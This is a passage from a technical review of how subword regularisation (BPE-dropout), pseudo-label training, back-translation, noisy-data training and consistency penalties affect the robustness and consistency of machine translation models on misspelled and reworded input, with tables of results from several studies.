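On clean English–German text, the three models scored within 0.2 BLEU of each other, well below the standard deviation of about 0.7, so these scores gave no reason to prefer one of them. With one word in ten misspelled, the ordinary model lost 26% of its BLEU score and the BPE-dropout model lost 16%, and consistency was 10 points higher with BPE-dropout.

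BPE-dropout scored higher than ordinary BPE on both measures in all eight translation directions, by 4 to 13 points on ROBUST and 4 to 11 on CONSIS. The standard deviations that Niu and colleagues report don't include variation from retraining the models, but chance differences between training runs are unlikely to favour the same method in all eight directions.

Random splits also helped with changes of letter case, probably because words in capitals are rare in training text and break into short pieces. With BPE-dropout, English–French robustness rose from 83.8 to 94.0 and consistency from 79.3 to 86.3. SentencePiece helped less, and for English–Finnish it didn't help.

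The clean scores contradict the earlier studies, in which random splits usually improved quality on clean text too. Niu and colleagues attribute this to their larger training sets, but that can't be the whole explanation. Their Finnish set was smaller than the 4.5 million German pairs on which Provilkov and colleagues gained 0.6 and 1.5 BLEU, yet the Finnish models gained almost nothing or got slightly worse. The studies also differ in their test sets and methods of preparing the splits, so it's hard to say which difference matters.

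### No clear gain on naturally noisy text

The advantage disappeared when Niu and colleagues tested the models on real text written by people. They used Reddit comments from MTNT, in four translation directions, and French restaurant reviews with English translations from 4SQ. On the Reddit comments, the English–French BPE-dropout model scored 33.39, compared with 34.15 for ordinary BPE, the same gap as on clean news. The French–English models tied at 45.84. On the restaurant reviews, BPE-dropout was 0.3 points ahead, well within the margin of error.

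Further training on Reddit comments or restaurant reviews raised all the scores, but again no method was consistently best. BPE-dropout was ahead by 0.4 to 0.7 points in three of the five tests and slightly behind in the other two.

Niu and colleagues suggest that the training data may already have contained the common natural misspellings. If so, even the ordinary model would have learned to translate them, and random splits would have helped little.

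The test may also have been too weak to detect a gain. BPE-dropout preserved an extra 6% of the English–French model's BLEU score on text with nearly five times as many misspellings as the English comments in the original MTNT collection. If the benefit is proportional to the number of misspellings, BPE-dropout should add about half a point to a score of 34, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.9. Random splits may therefore still help with real typos, but the result shows that gains of 4 to 8 points in consistency on artificial typos, as in the French and Japanese directions, can come with no clear gain in quality on text that users actually write.

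Some of the noise in Reddit comments also has nothing to do with spelling. Training a model on "unrelated" split in many ways does not help it translate "tbh".

### How far the correlation holds

Pooling several noise levels raises the correlations between consistency and robustness, which range from 0.91 to 0.98. Niu and colleagues' main results allow a stricter check because each type of noise has a fixed level.

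Eight of the 15 comparisons used misspellings and seven used changes in letter case, which Japanese input doesn't have. The three models ranked in the same order on consistency and robustness in 14 of the comparisons. The exception was English–Japanese with changed letter case, where BPE-dropout was slightly more robust than SentencePiece (88.9 compared with 88.3) but slightly less consistent (73.0 compared with 73.5). Both differences are small and could be due to chance.

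That is good evidence for this set of models, but it is weaker than 14 independent confirmations because the same three methods are compared each time. They nearly always rank in the same order, with BPE-dropout first and ordinary BPE last. The agreement might not hold for a method that affects the output in some other way.

Language pairs can rank differently on robustness and consistency. With BPE-dropout, the English–Japanese model is more robust to misspellings than the English–German one (91.3 compared with 83.6) but less consistent (63.2 compared with 70.7). Across all eight directions at this noise level, the correlation between the two measures is about 0.65 for ordinary BPE, 0.47 for SentencePiece and 0.35 for BPE-dropout. Niu and colleagues don't report these correlations, which are calculated here from their published table and are rough because each uses only eight points.

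A likely reason is that translations into some languages vary more, regardless of what causes the variation. When Hsu and colleagues retrained their models, the outputs changed much more for English–Japanese than for English–German. A low consistency score for Japanese may therefore mostly reflect how many ways the model can word a sentence.

The way Niu and colleagues measure robustness may strengthen the correlation too. Their measures of robustness and consistency both use BLEU, so both respond to changes of wording. Hsu and colleagues kept the same measure of consistency but used BLEURT for robustness, and found that the two were not as well correlated. In Hsu and colleagues' comparison, BPE-dropout improved both measures, but another method made translations more consistent without a matching gain in robustness.

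Tourni and Wijaya report similar patterns for consistency and robustness in their French–English and English–French models, which seems to support the correlation, but their consistency scores look odd. For the French–English model with the most human-translated training data and no machine-made data, consistency under misspelling is 41.5, almost the same as its BLEU score against the reference on the misspelled text (40.6). Niu and colleagues' French–English models scored between 73 and 79 for consistency. Tourni and Wijaya may have compared the outputs with the reference, as their printed formula implies. If they did, their "consistency" is another measure of quality, and its agreement with robustness is not evidence for or against the correlation.

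Translation quality on clean input can also fall as consistency rises. When Bremerman and colleagues trained models on all the available rewordings of each sentence instead of ten, consistency kept rising but BLEU fell.

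## Training on machine-made translations

BPE-dropout changes how a tokenizer splits the source text but leaves the human translations in the training data unchanged. Pseudo-label training adds machine-made translations to that data. A teacher model trains on human translations in the usual way, then translates many source sentences. A student model trains on the original pairs together with the teacher's. Hsu and colleagues use the term "pseudo-label training" for the step shared by two older techniques, self-training and distillation. Back-translation looks similar but swaps the roles of the two languages.

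| Technique | Text that people wrote | Text that a model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Self-training (forward-translation) | New sentences in the source language | Their translations, usually by a teacher of the same size |
| Distillation | The source sentences of the training data | New translations of them, usually by a larger teacher |
| Back-translation | Sentences in the target language | Source sentences for them, by a model that translates the other way |

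The difference matters because a model learns to read the source side of its data and to write the target side. Back-translation for an English–German model pairs real German sentences with machine-made English, so the student still learns to write German only from human-written text. In self-training or distillation, it learns to write partly from the teacher's output, including the teacher's mistakes. For this reason, *Leveraging Synthetic Audio Data for End-to-End Low-Resource Speech Translation* (2024) advises using forward-translation only with a high-quality system.

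### How a model can learn from its own output

A translation model can improve by training on its own translations. In *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation*, He, Gu and colleagues (2019) trained an English–German model on 100,000 sentence pairs, had it translate about 3.8 million more English sentences, and trained it further on those translations. After a final round of training on the 100,000 human-translated pairs, its BLEU score had risen from 15.6 to 17.5.

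Most of the gain depended on dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal values at each training step. (BPE-dropout is a different technique that varies how words are split.) Without dropout in the training round on machine-made pairs, the score rose only to 16.3. With dropout, the student has to produce the same translation from many slightly distorted internal versions of a sentence. He et al. think this makes the model smoother, meaning that it gives similar outputs for similar inputs.

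The researchers tested the idea on a simpler task, adding two whole numbers between 0 and 99. A small network learned from 250 sums and then trained on its own answers to 4,000 others. To measure smoothness, they grouped each pair of numbers with its immediate neighbours and calculated the standard deviation of the network's answers to the nine sums. The average standard deviation fell from 9.1 to 8.2. After further training on the 250 correct sums, the average error was 6.2, compared with 7.6 for the original network.

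A perfect adder would score about 1.2 on this measure, because neighbouring sums differ, so zero is not the right target. A program that always answered "100" would score 0. Smoothing tends to move a wrong answer towards the right value when its neighbours are right, but He and colleagues also show a case where it made correct answers worse because their neighbours were wrong.

If self-training works by smoothing the model over new inputs, new source sentences should help more than old ones. Hsu and colleagues checked this.

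### More consistent, but seldom more robust

Hsu and colleagues trained models to translate between English and each of German, Russian and Japanese, in both directions. They had 286 million sentence pairs for German, 34 million for Russian and 17.2 million for Japanese, and they split each set in half. The baseline trained on one half, as did a teacher model with the same design as the others. A same-source student trained on that half plus the teacher's translations of its source sentences. For a new-source student, the researchers used the teacher's translations of the source sentences in the other half instead of the human ones. An all-human model trained on both halves with the human translations.

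The test text was WMT news from 2021, with one word in ten misspelled by Niu and colleagues' method. There was no misspelled Japanese test set, so five directions remain. Each cell in the table lists the baseline, the same-source student, the new-source student and the all-human model, in that order. Robustness is the change in BLEURT, so a more negative number means a larger drop in quality.

| Direction | Consistency | Robustness |
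|---|---|---|
| English–German | 73.1 / 76.5 / 76.8 / 73.9 | −0.684 / −0.802 / −0.779 / −0.725 |
| English–Russian | 64.9 / 70.2 / 70.1 / 66.4 | −0.893 / −0.901 / −0.920 / −0.774 |
| English–Japanese | 59.3 / 64.5 / 64.5 / 59.3 | −0.844 / −0.959 / −0.905 / −0.834 |
| German–English | 76.9 / 80.0 / 80.2 / 77.4 | −1.246 / −1.300 / −1.320 / −1.202 |
| Russian–English | 84.2 / 87.6 / 87.0 / 85.6 | −0.442 / −0.391 / −0.430 / −0.363 |

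Both students were more consistent than the baseline in every direction, by 3 to 5 points, with a margin of error of about 1 point. But greater consistency did not bring greater robustness. The same-source student lost clearly more quality than the baseline for English–German and English–Japanese, and slightly more for German–English. Its robustness was almost unchanged for English–Russian and improved only for Russian–English, by about the margin of error.

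The students translated clean text a little better than the baseline, but they lost more quality on misspelled text and mostly scored below the baseline there. On misspelled text, the English–German baseline had a BLEURT score of −0.810 and the same-source student scored −0.917. For English–Japanese, the scores were −1.160 and −1.239.

The new-source student and the all-human model make the cleanest comparison because they trained on the same source sentences and the same number of pairs. The only difference is that a machine wrote half of the student's translations. In all five directions, the student is more consistent but loses more quality to typos, so choosing between the two by consistency alone would mean picking the less robust model. Some of the gaps in robustness are not much larger than the margin of error.

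New source sentences brought no advantage over old ones, which is evidence against the idea that students become smoother by covering more inputs. Even a teacher weaker than the baseline produced a student that was more consistent than the baseline. Hsu and colleagues tested teachers with one, two and four decoder layers. For translation out of English, the teachers averaged 24.1, 25.1 and 25.6 BLEU, and their students' consistency was 69.7, 70.4 and 70.1. The baseline, which had the same design as the two-layer teacher, had a consistency of 65.8.

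The size of the measured loss depends on the metric. In translation from English, misspellings lower the baseline's BLEURT score by 0.81 on average, about forty times the gap between the baseline and the student in quality on clean input. When Hsu and colleagues repeat the calculation with BERTScore in an appendix, the baseline's average falls from 0.849 by only 0.018, or about 2%. It is safer to look only at which model loses more than to read much into the size of either number.

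By that standard, pseudo-label training does not improve robustness on average on either metric. It is less certain whether it makes robustness worse. On BERTScore, the average losses of the baseline and the student are equal to three decimals, and they differ by no more than 0.002 in any single direction. However, BERTScore may be too insensitive to show a real difference, as it was with Parthasarathi and colleagues' scrambled sentences.

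One of Hsu and colleagues' examples shows that a translation can handle a typo correctly and still be wrong. The source sentence, about a drug trial, has "guven" for "given". The baseline copied the typo into the German but correctly translated "drug" as *ein Medikament*. The student's translation has no trace of the typo, but it uses *eine Droge*, which German speakers would normally take to mean a narcotic.

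The data support "consistent" and "stable" better than "robust" in the title of Amazon Science's own summary of the paper, *Making machine translation more robust consistent and stable*. In the paper, Hsu and colleagues recommend pseudo-label training wherever stable output matters. They say it doesn't sacrifice quality, which is true for clean text.

### Comparison with BPE-dropout and back-translation

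Hsu and colleagues also trained models with BPE-dropout and with back-translation. The table shows averages for the three directions out of English. In the last row, the teacher picked each translation at random from its eight best candidates instead of always using the best one. "Complexity" measures how varied the translations in the training data are.

| Training | Consistency, misspellings | Robustness, misspellings | Consistency, GMEG | Retraining stability | Complexity |
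|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.8 | −0.81 | 77.6 | 62.2 | 3.74 |
| BPE-dropout | 71.9 | −0.55 | 78.7 | 61.7 | 3.90 |
| Back-translation | 64.8 | −0.93 | 77.2 | 65.4 | 3.64 |
| Pseudo-labels | 70.4 | −0.87 | 80.7 | 74.1 | 3.54 |
| Pseudo-labels, random draw | 69.9 | −0.87 | 80.4 | 72.0 | 3.56 |

BPE-dropout and pseudo-labels reach nearly the same consistency on misspelled text, but only BPE-dropout reduces the loss of quality, by about a third. A tester without reference translations would therefore judge the two methods about equally effective. BERTScore also falls less with BPE-dropout (0.011) than with pseudo-labels or the baseline (both 0.018).

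(The −0.87 for ordinary pseudo-labels seems to come from the wrong condition. It equals the average of the new-source students, while the same-source students, to which the rest of the row appears to belong, average −0.89. The ranking stays the same.)

The order reverses on GMEG, the collection of natural English errors, where pseudo-labels raised consistency by 3.2 points and BPE-dropout by only 1.1. Random word splits prepare a model for misspellings, but many of the errors in GMEG are grammatical, and every word in them may be spelled correctly. There are no reference translations, so it is unknown whether the more consistent translations were also better.

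Back-translation slightly reduced consistency on both kinds of noise and increased the loss of quality, although it improved BLEU on clean text by 0.8. The drop in consistency is small enough to be due to chance, but it also occurred in translation into English (80.5 to 80.0).

### Do simpler training data explain it?

Hsu and colleagues suspect that the teacher's translations are simpler than human ones. A human translator might render "drug" as *Medikament*, *Arzneimittel* or *Droge*, depending on context and personal taste, while a model chooses the most likely word more often. A student trained on fewer alternatives should then have fewer nearly tied translations to switch between.

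They measured this with a method from research on non-autoregressive models, which write all the words of a translation at once and easily mix up alternative wordings. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) introduced the measure and found that a teacher's translations were much less complex than the original ones. A program first links each source word in the training data to the word that translates it. The complexity of the data is then the average uncertainty about the translation of a source word:

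$$C = -\frac{1}{|V_x|}\sum_{x \in V_x}\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

$V_x$ is the source vocabulary, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the share of occurrences of $x$ that the program links to $y$. The negative of the inner sum is the entropy of one word's translations. If "drug" always became *Medikament*, this entropy would be 0.

Suppose human translators render "drug" as *Medikament* half the time and as *Arzneimittel* and *Droge* a quarter of the time each. The entropy of these translations, using natural logarithms, is 1.04. If the teacher model produces *Medikament* 90% of the time and the others 5% each, the entropy is 0.39. Mixing the two sets in equal parts gives shares of 70%, 15% and 15% and an entropy of 0.82. Hsu and colleagues mix human and machine translations in this way, which is why their complexity scores differ so little.

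*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) also cites findings that machine translations have less varied structure and less rich vocabulary than human ones. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Distilled Data Complexity Impact the Quality and Confidence*, found that this loss of vocabulary was the main reason distillation made models more confident. A more confident model has a wider gap in probability between its best and second-best wording, so a small change in the input is less likely to swap them. But Xu and colleagues studied non-autoregressive models, and the effect may differ in ordinary autoregressive ones.

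Across the five kinds of training, simpler data always goes with higher retraining stability, meaning that two separately trained models produce more similar translations. This holds both out of English and into English. But the drop in complexity doesn't predict the size of the gain in stability. Back-translation lowers complexity by 0.10 and adds 3 points of stability, while pseudo-labels lower it by 0.20 and add 12.

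The explanation doesn't hold for consistency under misspelling. Back-translation simplifies the data but doesn't make the model more consistent, and BPE-dropout makes the model most consistent but gives the most complex data. That complexity is probably partly a by-product of how BPE-dropout works, since splitting the same word in several ways creates more pairings of pieces even when the translation stays the same.

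A better explanation may be that a typo can either switch the model from one acceptable wording to another or make a word unrecognisable. Simpler training data would reduce the harmless rewordings, which would raise consistency and retraining stability but not prevent the loss of quality. BPE-dropout would help the model recognise the damaged word, which would raise consistency and robustness but not retraining stability, since retraining damages no words. This would fit most of the table, including the reversed order on GMEG, where fewer words are misspelled. It would not explain why some students lost more quality than the baseline. Nobody in these studies has tested the explanation directly, which would require people to sort each model's changed translations into harmless and harmful ones.

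The entropy formula can't detect translation errors. *Source and Target Bidirectional Knowledge Distillation for End-to-end Speech Translation* (2021) points out that bad translations can also make data simpler. A teacher that translated "drug" as *Medikament* in a report about cocaine would lower the entropy but introduce an error. Hsu and colleagues report only complexity, but the 2021 study also measures faithfulness, which is how closely the links between source and target words in the new data match those in the original data.

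### Retraining the same model

Hsu and colleagues found that pseudo-labels nearly doubled the share of translations that stayed identical when they retrained the English–German model, from 14.2% to 27.9%, and raised the similarity of the outputs from 72.5 to 82.0. Two students with different teachers, and therefore different training data, were nearly as similar (81.5). A student trained on a mix of human translations and the earlier model's output was only a little more similar to the earlier model (75.4) than two baselines were to each other.

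Overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples, probably isn't the main reason for the instability. Back-translation also reduced overfitting but added only 3 points of stability.

For three translation directions, two professional annotators rated the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers counted a regression only when both annotators rated the new translation lower than the old one. Pseudo-labels cut the share of regressions from 18.0% to 7.4% for German and from 16.1% to 10.2% for Russian. For Japanese, the wording became more stable without any gain in quality. The similarity of the outputs rose from 53.6 to 65.1, but the share of regressions barely changed (14.9% and 15.0%).

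These ratings also give a rough idea of how many changes matter. Neither of the two baseline training runs is really the "new" one, so Hsu and colleagues average the results of treating each as the new one in turn. For German, about 18% of sentences got worse and 18% got better on this average. Since 86% of the translations changed in some way, the annotators agreed on a difference in quality for roughly four in ten of those.

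### Translation without human translations

Back-translation can also replace human translations altogether. Tourni and Wijaya trained unsupervised models, which learn from separate texts in two languages without sentence pairs. The model repeatedly translates text into the other language and learns to recover the original from its own translation. It is also trained to restore sentences from damaged copies, which might be expected to help with typos.

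The detailed results for French don't support the claim in their introduction that unsupervised models tend to be more robust and more consistent. When the letter case of the English input changed, the unsupervised model kept 66% of its BLEU score, while models trained on at least some human-translated data kept between 63% and 68%. From French into English, the unsupervised model also kept 66%, while the others kept between 67% and 79%.

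The unsupervised models were by far the least consistent. Under misspelling, the English–French model scored 17.8 and the French–English one 16.5. Models trained on only 22,000 human-translated pairs, without back-translation, scored 26.0 and 31.3, and those trained on 23 million pairs scored 35.4 and 41.5. If Tourni and Wijaya did compare the output with the reference, these scores only show that the unsupervised models translate less well, since they scored about 22 BLEU on clean text and the models trained on 23 million pairs scored about 42.

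The appendix supports the claim only for Gujarati and, in part, Kazakh, where the unsupervised models scored between 0.4 and 1.0 BLEU. At that level, almost nothing in the output matches the reference. A few chance matches can sharply change the ratio of two such scores, so the ratio is not a useful measure of robustness.

### Hallucinations in machine-made data

A hallucination is a translation that has little or nothing to do with the source, although it may read well. Mismatched sentence pairs in the training data can cause hallucinations. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) asked whether distillation and back-translation make hallucinations more frequent. They had German–English teacher models translate the 160,000 German sentences the models had been trained on, and used a program to count suspected hallucinations.

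The human translations contained 41 suspected cases, and translations by a teacher trained on them contained 120. The researchers then added noise to the training data by pairing each of 21 unrelated English sentences with 1,000 different German ones. Translations by another teacher, trained on this noisier data, contained 688 suspected cases. The program checked only the 1% of translations least similar in meaning to their sources, so it could have found at most about 1,600.

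For back-translation, the teachers translated a million English sentences. With the same kind of noise, the program found 7,280 suspected hallucinations out of a possible 10,000, but with two other kinds it found only 3 and 12. Back-translation can therefore multiply some kinds of noise. Raunak and colleagues didn't run this test with a teacher trained on clean data, so their results don't show whether back-translation causes trouble when the data are reasonably clean.

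The researchers examined the machine-made data but didn't train students on them. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained students for five translation directions between German, English, Polish and French. Unlike Hsu and colleagues, they trained their students only on the teacher's translations. The students translated better than baselines of the same size trained on the human translations, but on average they got stuck repeating a phrase 31% more often. One student translated a sentence about stewards as "Die Heiligen sind in der Regel in der Regel in der Regel" ("the saints are as a rule as a rule as a rule").

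Such failures are very rare. For English–German, the student repeated itself in 21 of every 100,000 translations and the baseline in 14. The increase varied widely between language pairs, and there was none for Polish–English. The teachers had always chosen the most likely next token. When they used beam search instead, the English–German student repeated itself less often than the baseline. Another remedy was to train the teacher briefly on 500,000 sentence pairs that it already translated confidently and almost exactly as in the data. This cut the students' repetitions by more than half.

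Dankers and Raunak also counted translations that a model gave to at least five different source sentences. They excluded translations with a high automatic quality score, because several sources can correctly share one translation. For example, "Thank you for your visit at our website" and "Thanks for visiting our website" can share a German translation, as Bremerman and colleagues would want. The remaining translations, or stock outputs, were about 14% more common in students than in baselines. A consistency test can't detect a stock output that also appears when the source has a typo, because the translation stays the same.

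Distillation doesn't always increase hallucinations. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) looked for translations that became much worse after a small change to the source. SMaLL-100, which its developers distilled from a large version of M2M-100, produced fewer such translations than its teacher. When translating into Asturian, though, both did much worse than a smaller version of M2M-100. Comparing a student with its teacher is also a different test from comparing it with a baseline of its own size, as Dankers and Raunak did.

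### Language models as teachers

Large language models now often produce the translations that other systems train on. *TransClean* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which GPT-4o translated text into several languages that have little training data. The translations contained errors but still improved the systems trained on them. *Enhancing Document-Level Machine Translation via Filtered Synthetic Corpora and Two-Stage LLM Adaptation* (2026) filters such data before training and warns that BLEU doesn't detect added or missing information.

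At least some models of this kind still handle unknown words poorly. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) used grammar books to create training data. Its best model for Kalamang, a small language of Indonesia, tended to repeat prominent words or insert unrelated content when the input contained unknown words. A misspelled word can be just as unfamiliar to a model, so typos might cause the same errors.

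Hsu and colleagues' teachers were small translation networks, and it is unclear whether a language model would make its students as consistent. Dankers and Raunak say they did not test distillation from language models. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* notes that language models translate more fluently and less literally than earlier systems. If their wording is also more varied, the training data would be less simple, and the students should be less stable if Hsu and colleagues' explanation is right.

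## Training on altered inputs and penalising changed outputs

Pseudo-label students became more consistent without training on any deliberately altered sentences. A more direct approach is to alter source sentences and pair each altered version with the original translation, so that the model learns to translate both versions alike. Another is to add a penalty to the training loss when the model's predictions for the two versions differ. Unlike the added pairs, which train the model to match a human translation, the penalty only encourages the two predictions to match each other, so a model can avoid it by making the same mistake in both.

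### Training on noisy text

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether training on one kind of noise prepares a model for another. They translated TED talks into English with a network that builds a representation of each word from its letters. For each kind of noise, they made a noisy copy of the training text and trained a model on that copy alone.

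Belinkov and Bisk's noise was far heavier than Niu and colleagues' one misspelling in ten words. One program swapped two letters in every word of four or more letters, another put the letters of every word in random order, and a third replaced one letter in every word with its neighbour on the keyboard. Belinkov and Bisk also collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' texts, and inserted one wherever their collection had an entry for the word. This changed about 40% of the German words. The table gives BLEU scores for German–English, with the test text across the top.

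| Training text | Clean | Swapped | Scrambled | Wrong keys | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Swapped letters | 32.7 | 34.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 13.4 |
| Scrambled letters | 33.7 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Wrong keys | 32.9 | 10.1 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Real errors | 25.8 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| Scrambled, wrong keys and real errors | 31.3 | 30.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

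Training on scrambled words also helped the model handle swapped letters, which are a mild form of scrambling, but training on swapped letters didn't help it with scrambled words. Otherwise, training on one kind of noise hardly helped with any other. No kind of artificial noise noticeably changed the score on real errors. Training on a mixture of three kinds of noise worked for all three, but lowered the score on clean text by 3.5 points.

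The model trained on real errors lost 9 points on clean text and translated misspelled text better than correct text. This is probably because the noisy copy replaced the clean text, so the model never saw the correct spelling of any word in the error collection. Its score of 34.6 on real errors is also less impressive because it had probably seen many of the test misspellings in training. The same collection supplied the errors for both the training and the test text, and it covered only 1,344 German words, with an average of 2.5 errors each.

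Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the real German errors. Roughly a third were words spelled as they sound, such as *Tud* for *Tut*, and another third left out a letter, such as *erfaren* for *erfahren*. Their artificial noise never left out letters.

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) included missing letters in their noise and got much better results. Their models regained 20% (Czech) to 50% (German) of the BLEU points lost to real errors. On German–English text with as many real errors as possible, the score rose from 12.49 to 23.34. When they tried each kind of noise separately, deleting letters helped by far the most, followed by inserting them. Scores on clean text changed by less than 1 point in either direction. In the separate tests, 90% of the training data stayed clean, which may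 be why the noise did so little harm.

But Karpukhin and colleagues found that this training had no significant effect on translations of the Reddit comments in MTNT. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) reports that training on noise modelled on social media text recovered some of the quality lost on natural noise.

Naver Labs Europe won a 2019 contest on translating Reddit comments with a system trained partly on noisy copies of its training sentences, each marked with a tag. Li, Michel and colleagues (2019), in *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness*, note that the team gave no detailed breakdown of what each of its methods contributed. Removing faulty sentence pairs from the training data improved the team's score by more than 5 BLEU, so its win is weak evidence that training on noisy text helps.

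Correcting the text before translating it avoids retraining. When Belinkov and Bisk ran German text with real errors through Google's spell checker and accepted the first suggestion each time, Google Translate's score rose from 18.6 to 25.0, compared with 38.7 on clean text. For Czech, which has many word endings to choose from, the spell checker lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2.

Belinkov and Bisk report only BLEU against a reference, so they did not measure consistency.

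### Training on rewordings

Bremerman and colleagues trained M2M-100 further on Duolingo's groups of sentences that should share one English translation, then measured both quality and consistency. They trained it on the most common rewording of each sentence, on ten random rewordings, or on all of them. Each cell in the table gives BLEU and then CONSIST, which is 100 if every sentence in a group gets the same translation.

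| Further training | Hungarian | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 / 55.8 | 44.6 / 52.4 | 49.5 / 54.7 |
| Most common rewording | 52.7 / 60.6 | 55.8 / 60.0 | 51.2 / 47.3 |
| Ten random rewordings | 65.9 / 75.7 | 65.2 / 73.8 | 67.3 / 72.3 |
| All rewordings | 65.5 / 78.8 | 55.3 / 75.2 | 66.7 / 77.6 |

Ten rewordings gave the best balance. Using all the rewordings made the models more consistent, but the Japanese model lost 10 points of BLEU. The Hungarian and Portuguese models lost only about half a point, no more than the typical variation between random choices of ten. In smaller models that Bremerman and colleagues trained for a single language pair, BLEU fell by 3.3 points for Hungarian, 3.9 for Portuguese and 9.2 for Japanese.

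Consistency can improve while translation quality falls. When the small Japanese model was trained on all rewordings instead of ten, the average number of different translations per group fell from 15.2 to 9.1, but the share of translations that exactly matched the reference also fell, from 33.0% to 22.6%.

A possible reason is that the Japanese training data contains 860,000 source sentences but only 2,500 English ones. Each English sentence therefore appears about 340 times in every pass through the data, so the model may start to reproduce memorised English sentences. Each appears about 130 times in the Portuguese data and 60 times in the Hungarian, and the three languages rank in the same order by loss in BLEU. Three languages are too few to confirm this explanation, and Bremerman and colleagues don't test it.

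The comparison between one rewording and ten also mixes two differences, because the single rewording is the most common one and the ten are random. Bremerman and colleagues separate the two in the appendix, using the small models. For Portuguese, training on the most common rewording gave a BLEU score of 42.0 and a CONSIST score of 34.2. One random rewording per sentence gave 52.4 and 51.6, and ten random ones gave 56.9 and 59.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from including less common wordings. For Hungarian, ten random rewordings gave better consistency than one (62.9 compared with 56.3) but about the same BLEU score (46.6 compared with 46.3), which is useful to anyone who can't pay for ten human rewordings of every sentence.

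The training also helped with languages that weren't in the added data. M2M-100 translated Korean with a BLEU score of 45.5 and a CONSIST score of 58.5. After training on the most common rewordings in another language, it scored 59.4 and 66.1, and after training on ten random ones it scored 64.0 and 73.2. Training without varied wording therefore produced three quarters of the gain in BLEU, probably because the model adapted to the short, simple sentences of a language course. Variety accounted for about half of the gain in consistency. The pattern for Vietnamese was similar, and combining data from all three training languages raised both scores further for Korean and Vietnamese. Japanese data helped Korean more, while Hungarian data helped Vietnamese more.

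Human rewordings are expensive, so Bremerman and colleagues also tried making them with a program. They took the most common version of each sentence and added nine altered copies. In Hungarian and Portuguese, the program changed letter case or inserted, deleted or replaced characters. In Japanese, it followed simple rules, such as replacing a pronoun or adding an emphatic particle to the end of the sentence.

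They conclude that the artificial copies improved the models, though much less than human rewordings did, but their figures show a clear improvement only for Portuguese. The Japanese model scored 55.5 BLEU and 60.3 CONSIST with the nine artificial copies, and 55.8 and 60.0 with only the common sentence from which the program made them. For Hungarian, the scores were slightly lower with the copies than without them. Portuguese improved by 1.6 points of BLEU and 4.1 of CONSIST, but its consistency was still below that of the original M2M-100.

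Models trained on human rewordings generally did slightly worse than M2M-100 on ordinary test sentences from other sources, and they did worse on Japanese Reddit comments. Training on common sentences beat training on random rewordings on the most common version of each Duolingo sentence, but did worse on the least common version. A developer who tests only on typical sentences could therefore pick the model that handles unusual ones less well.

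### The penalty and its weight

Instead of relying on added examples, a developer can build consistency into the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. For a source sentence $x$, its altered version $x'$ and the reference translation $y$, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda\, D\big(p(\cdot \mid x),\; p(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary translation loss, which is small if the model gives the reference a high probability. $D$ measures how much the model's predictions from the two versions differ, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. The usual choice for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities for the next piece of the translation, it is

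$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The program adds up this quantity over all positions in the translation.

Suppose a model translating the clean sentence gives "It" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "That" 0.4. If the misspelled sentence changes these to 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.02. If it changes them to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.75. When the reference starts with "It", the translation loss for this word is 0.51. With a weight of 1 on the divergence, the total loss is 0.53 in the first case and 1.26 in the second. With a weight of 5, the totals are 0.61 and 4.26. Most of the 4.26 comes from the divergence, so training in the second case would mostly bring the two predictions closer together.

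If the penalty's weight is too large, training favours agreement between outputs over correct translation. An extreme weight pushes the model towards ignoring its source, because a model that does so has no divergence, like the program that always prints the same sentence. A less extreme weight can still make the model ignore small differences that matter, such as the one letter between "cat" and "car".

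*R-Drop* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) runs the same unaltered sentence through the network twice. Dropout switches off different internal values each time, so the two predictions differ slightly, and the penalty is the average of the KL divergences between them in both directions. The German–English model scored 34.64 BLEU without the method, 36.05 with a penalty weight of 1, 37.25 with 5 and 36.95 with 10, so even a weight of 10 was much better than none. The best weight might be lower when the sentences are altered, because some alterations should change the translation.

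R-Drop raised the average BLEU score on eight small translation tasks from 32.4 to 34.7. Liang and colleagues report their translation results in BLEU, which doesn't measure whether R-Drop reduces how much a typo changes the output.

Even if the penalty is small during training, similar outputs aren't guaranteed. If a typo moves the probabilities of two words from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the divergence is only 0.0008, but a search that always takes the most likely word now chooses the other one. In training, the decoder reads the reference up to each position, so its predictions for the original and altered inputs always follow the same words. When it translates, they may follow different words. Consistency therefore has to be measured on finished translations.

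### Making the encoder ignore the change

In *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018) measured the consistency of finished translations, but only before applying their method. When they replaced one word in each Chinese sentence with a synonym, 69.74% of the English translations changed, and the BLEU score between the old and new translations was 79.01. In one case, replacing *bupa* with *buwei*, which also means "not afraid of", changed the translation from "They are not afraid of difficulties to make Go AI" to "They are not afraid to make Go AI".

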